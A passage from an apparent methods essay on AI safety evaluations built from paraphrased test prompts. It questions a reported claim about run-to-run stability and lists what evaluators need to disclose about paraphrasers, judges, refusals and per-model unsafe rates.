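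Repeated runs can appear more informative than they are. Gautam and colleagues report that scores settle to within about one point by ten runs. For safe targets, a single run was on average 8.3 points from the ten-run mean (on a 100-point scale), and the mean of nine runs was only 0.9 points from it. But the second figure follows from the first, because leaving out one of ten runs always moves the mean by a ninth of that run's distance from it (8.3 / 9 ≈ 0.9). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the mean of ten fresh runs would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) also points out that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the particular prompt and model used.

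### What to disclose

Gautam and colleagues treat the scenarios, auditor, judge and settings as one instrument, so that changing any of them means the scores are no longer directly comparable. For a paraphrase test, readers need at least the following:

- the paraphraser's name and exact version, its full instruction and temperature, and how many candidates it wrote per seed;
- how many seeds the paraphraser refused and how many candidates the filter rejected, as separate figures, since refusals can remove whole subjects from the test;
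- the intent-preservation rate for each paraphraser, and whether a person or a model checked it;
- the judge's version and instruction, and whether it was given the seed, the paraphrase or both;
- any model, or close relative of a model, that held more than one role;
- the unsafe rate for every pairing of target and paraphraser, with the number of seeds behind it.

The last item lets readers calculate the own-text effect or leave out a compromised cell. *OpenSafeIntent* names GPT-5.4 as its paraphraser, so readers know to treat that model's score with caution. With a second paraphraser and a table of pairings, they could also have estimated the size of the effect.
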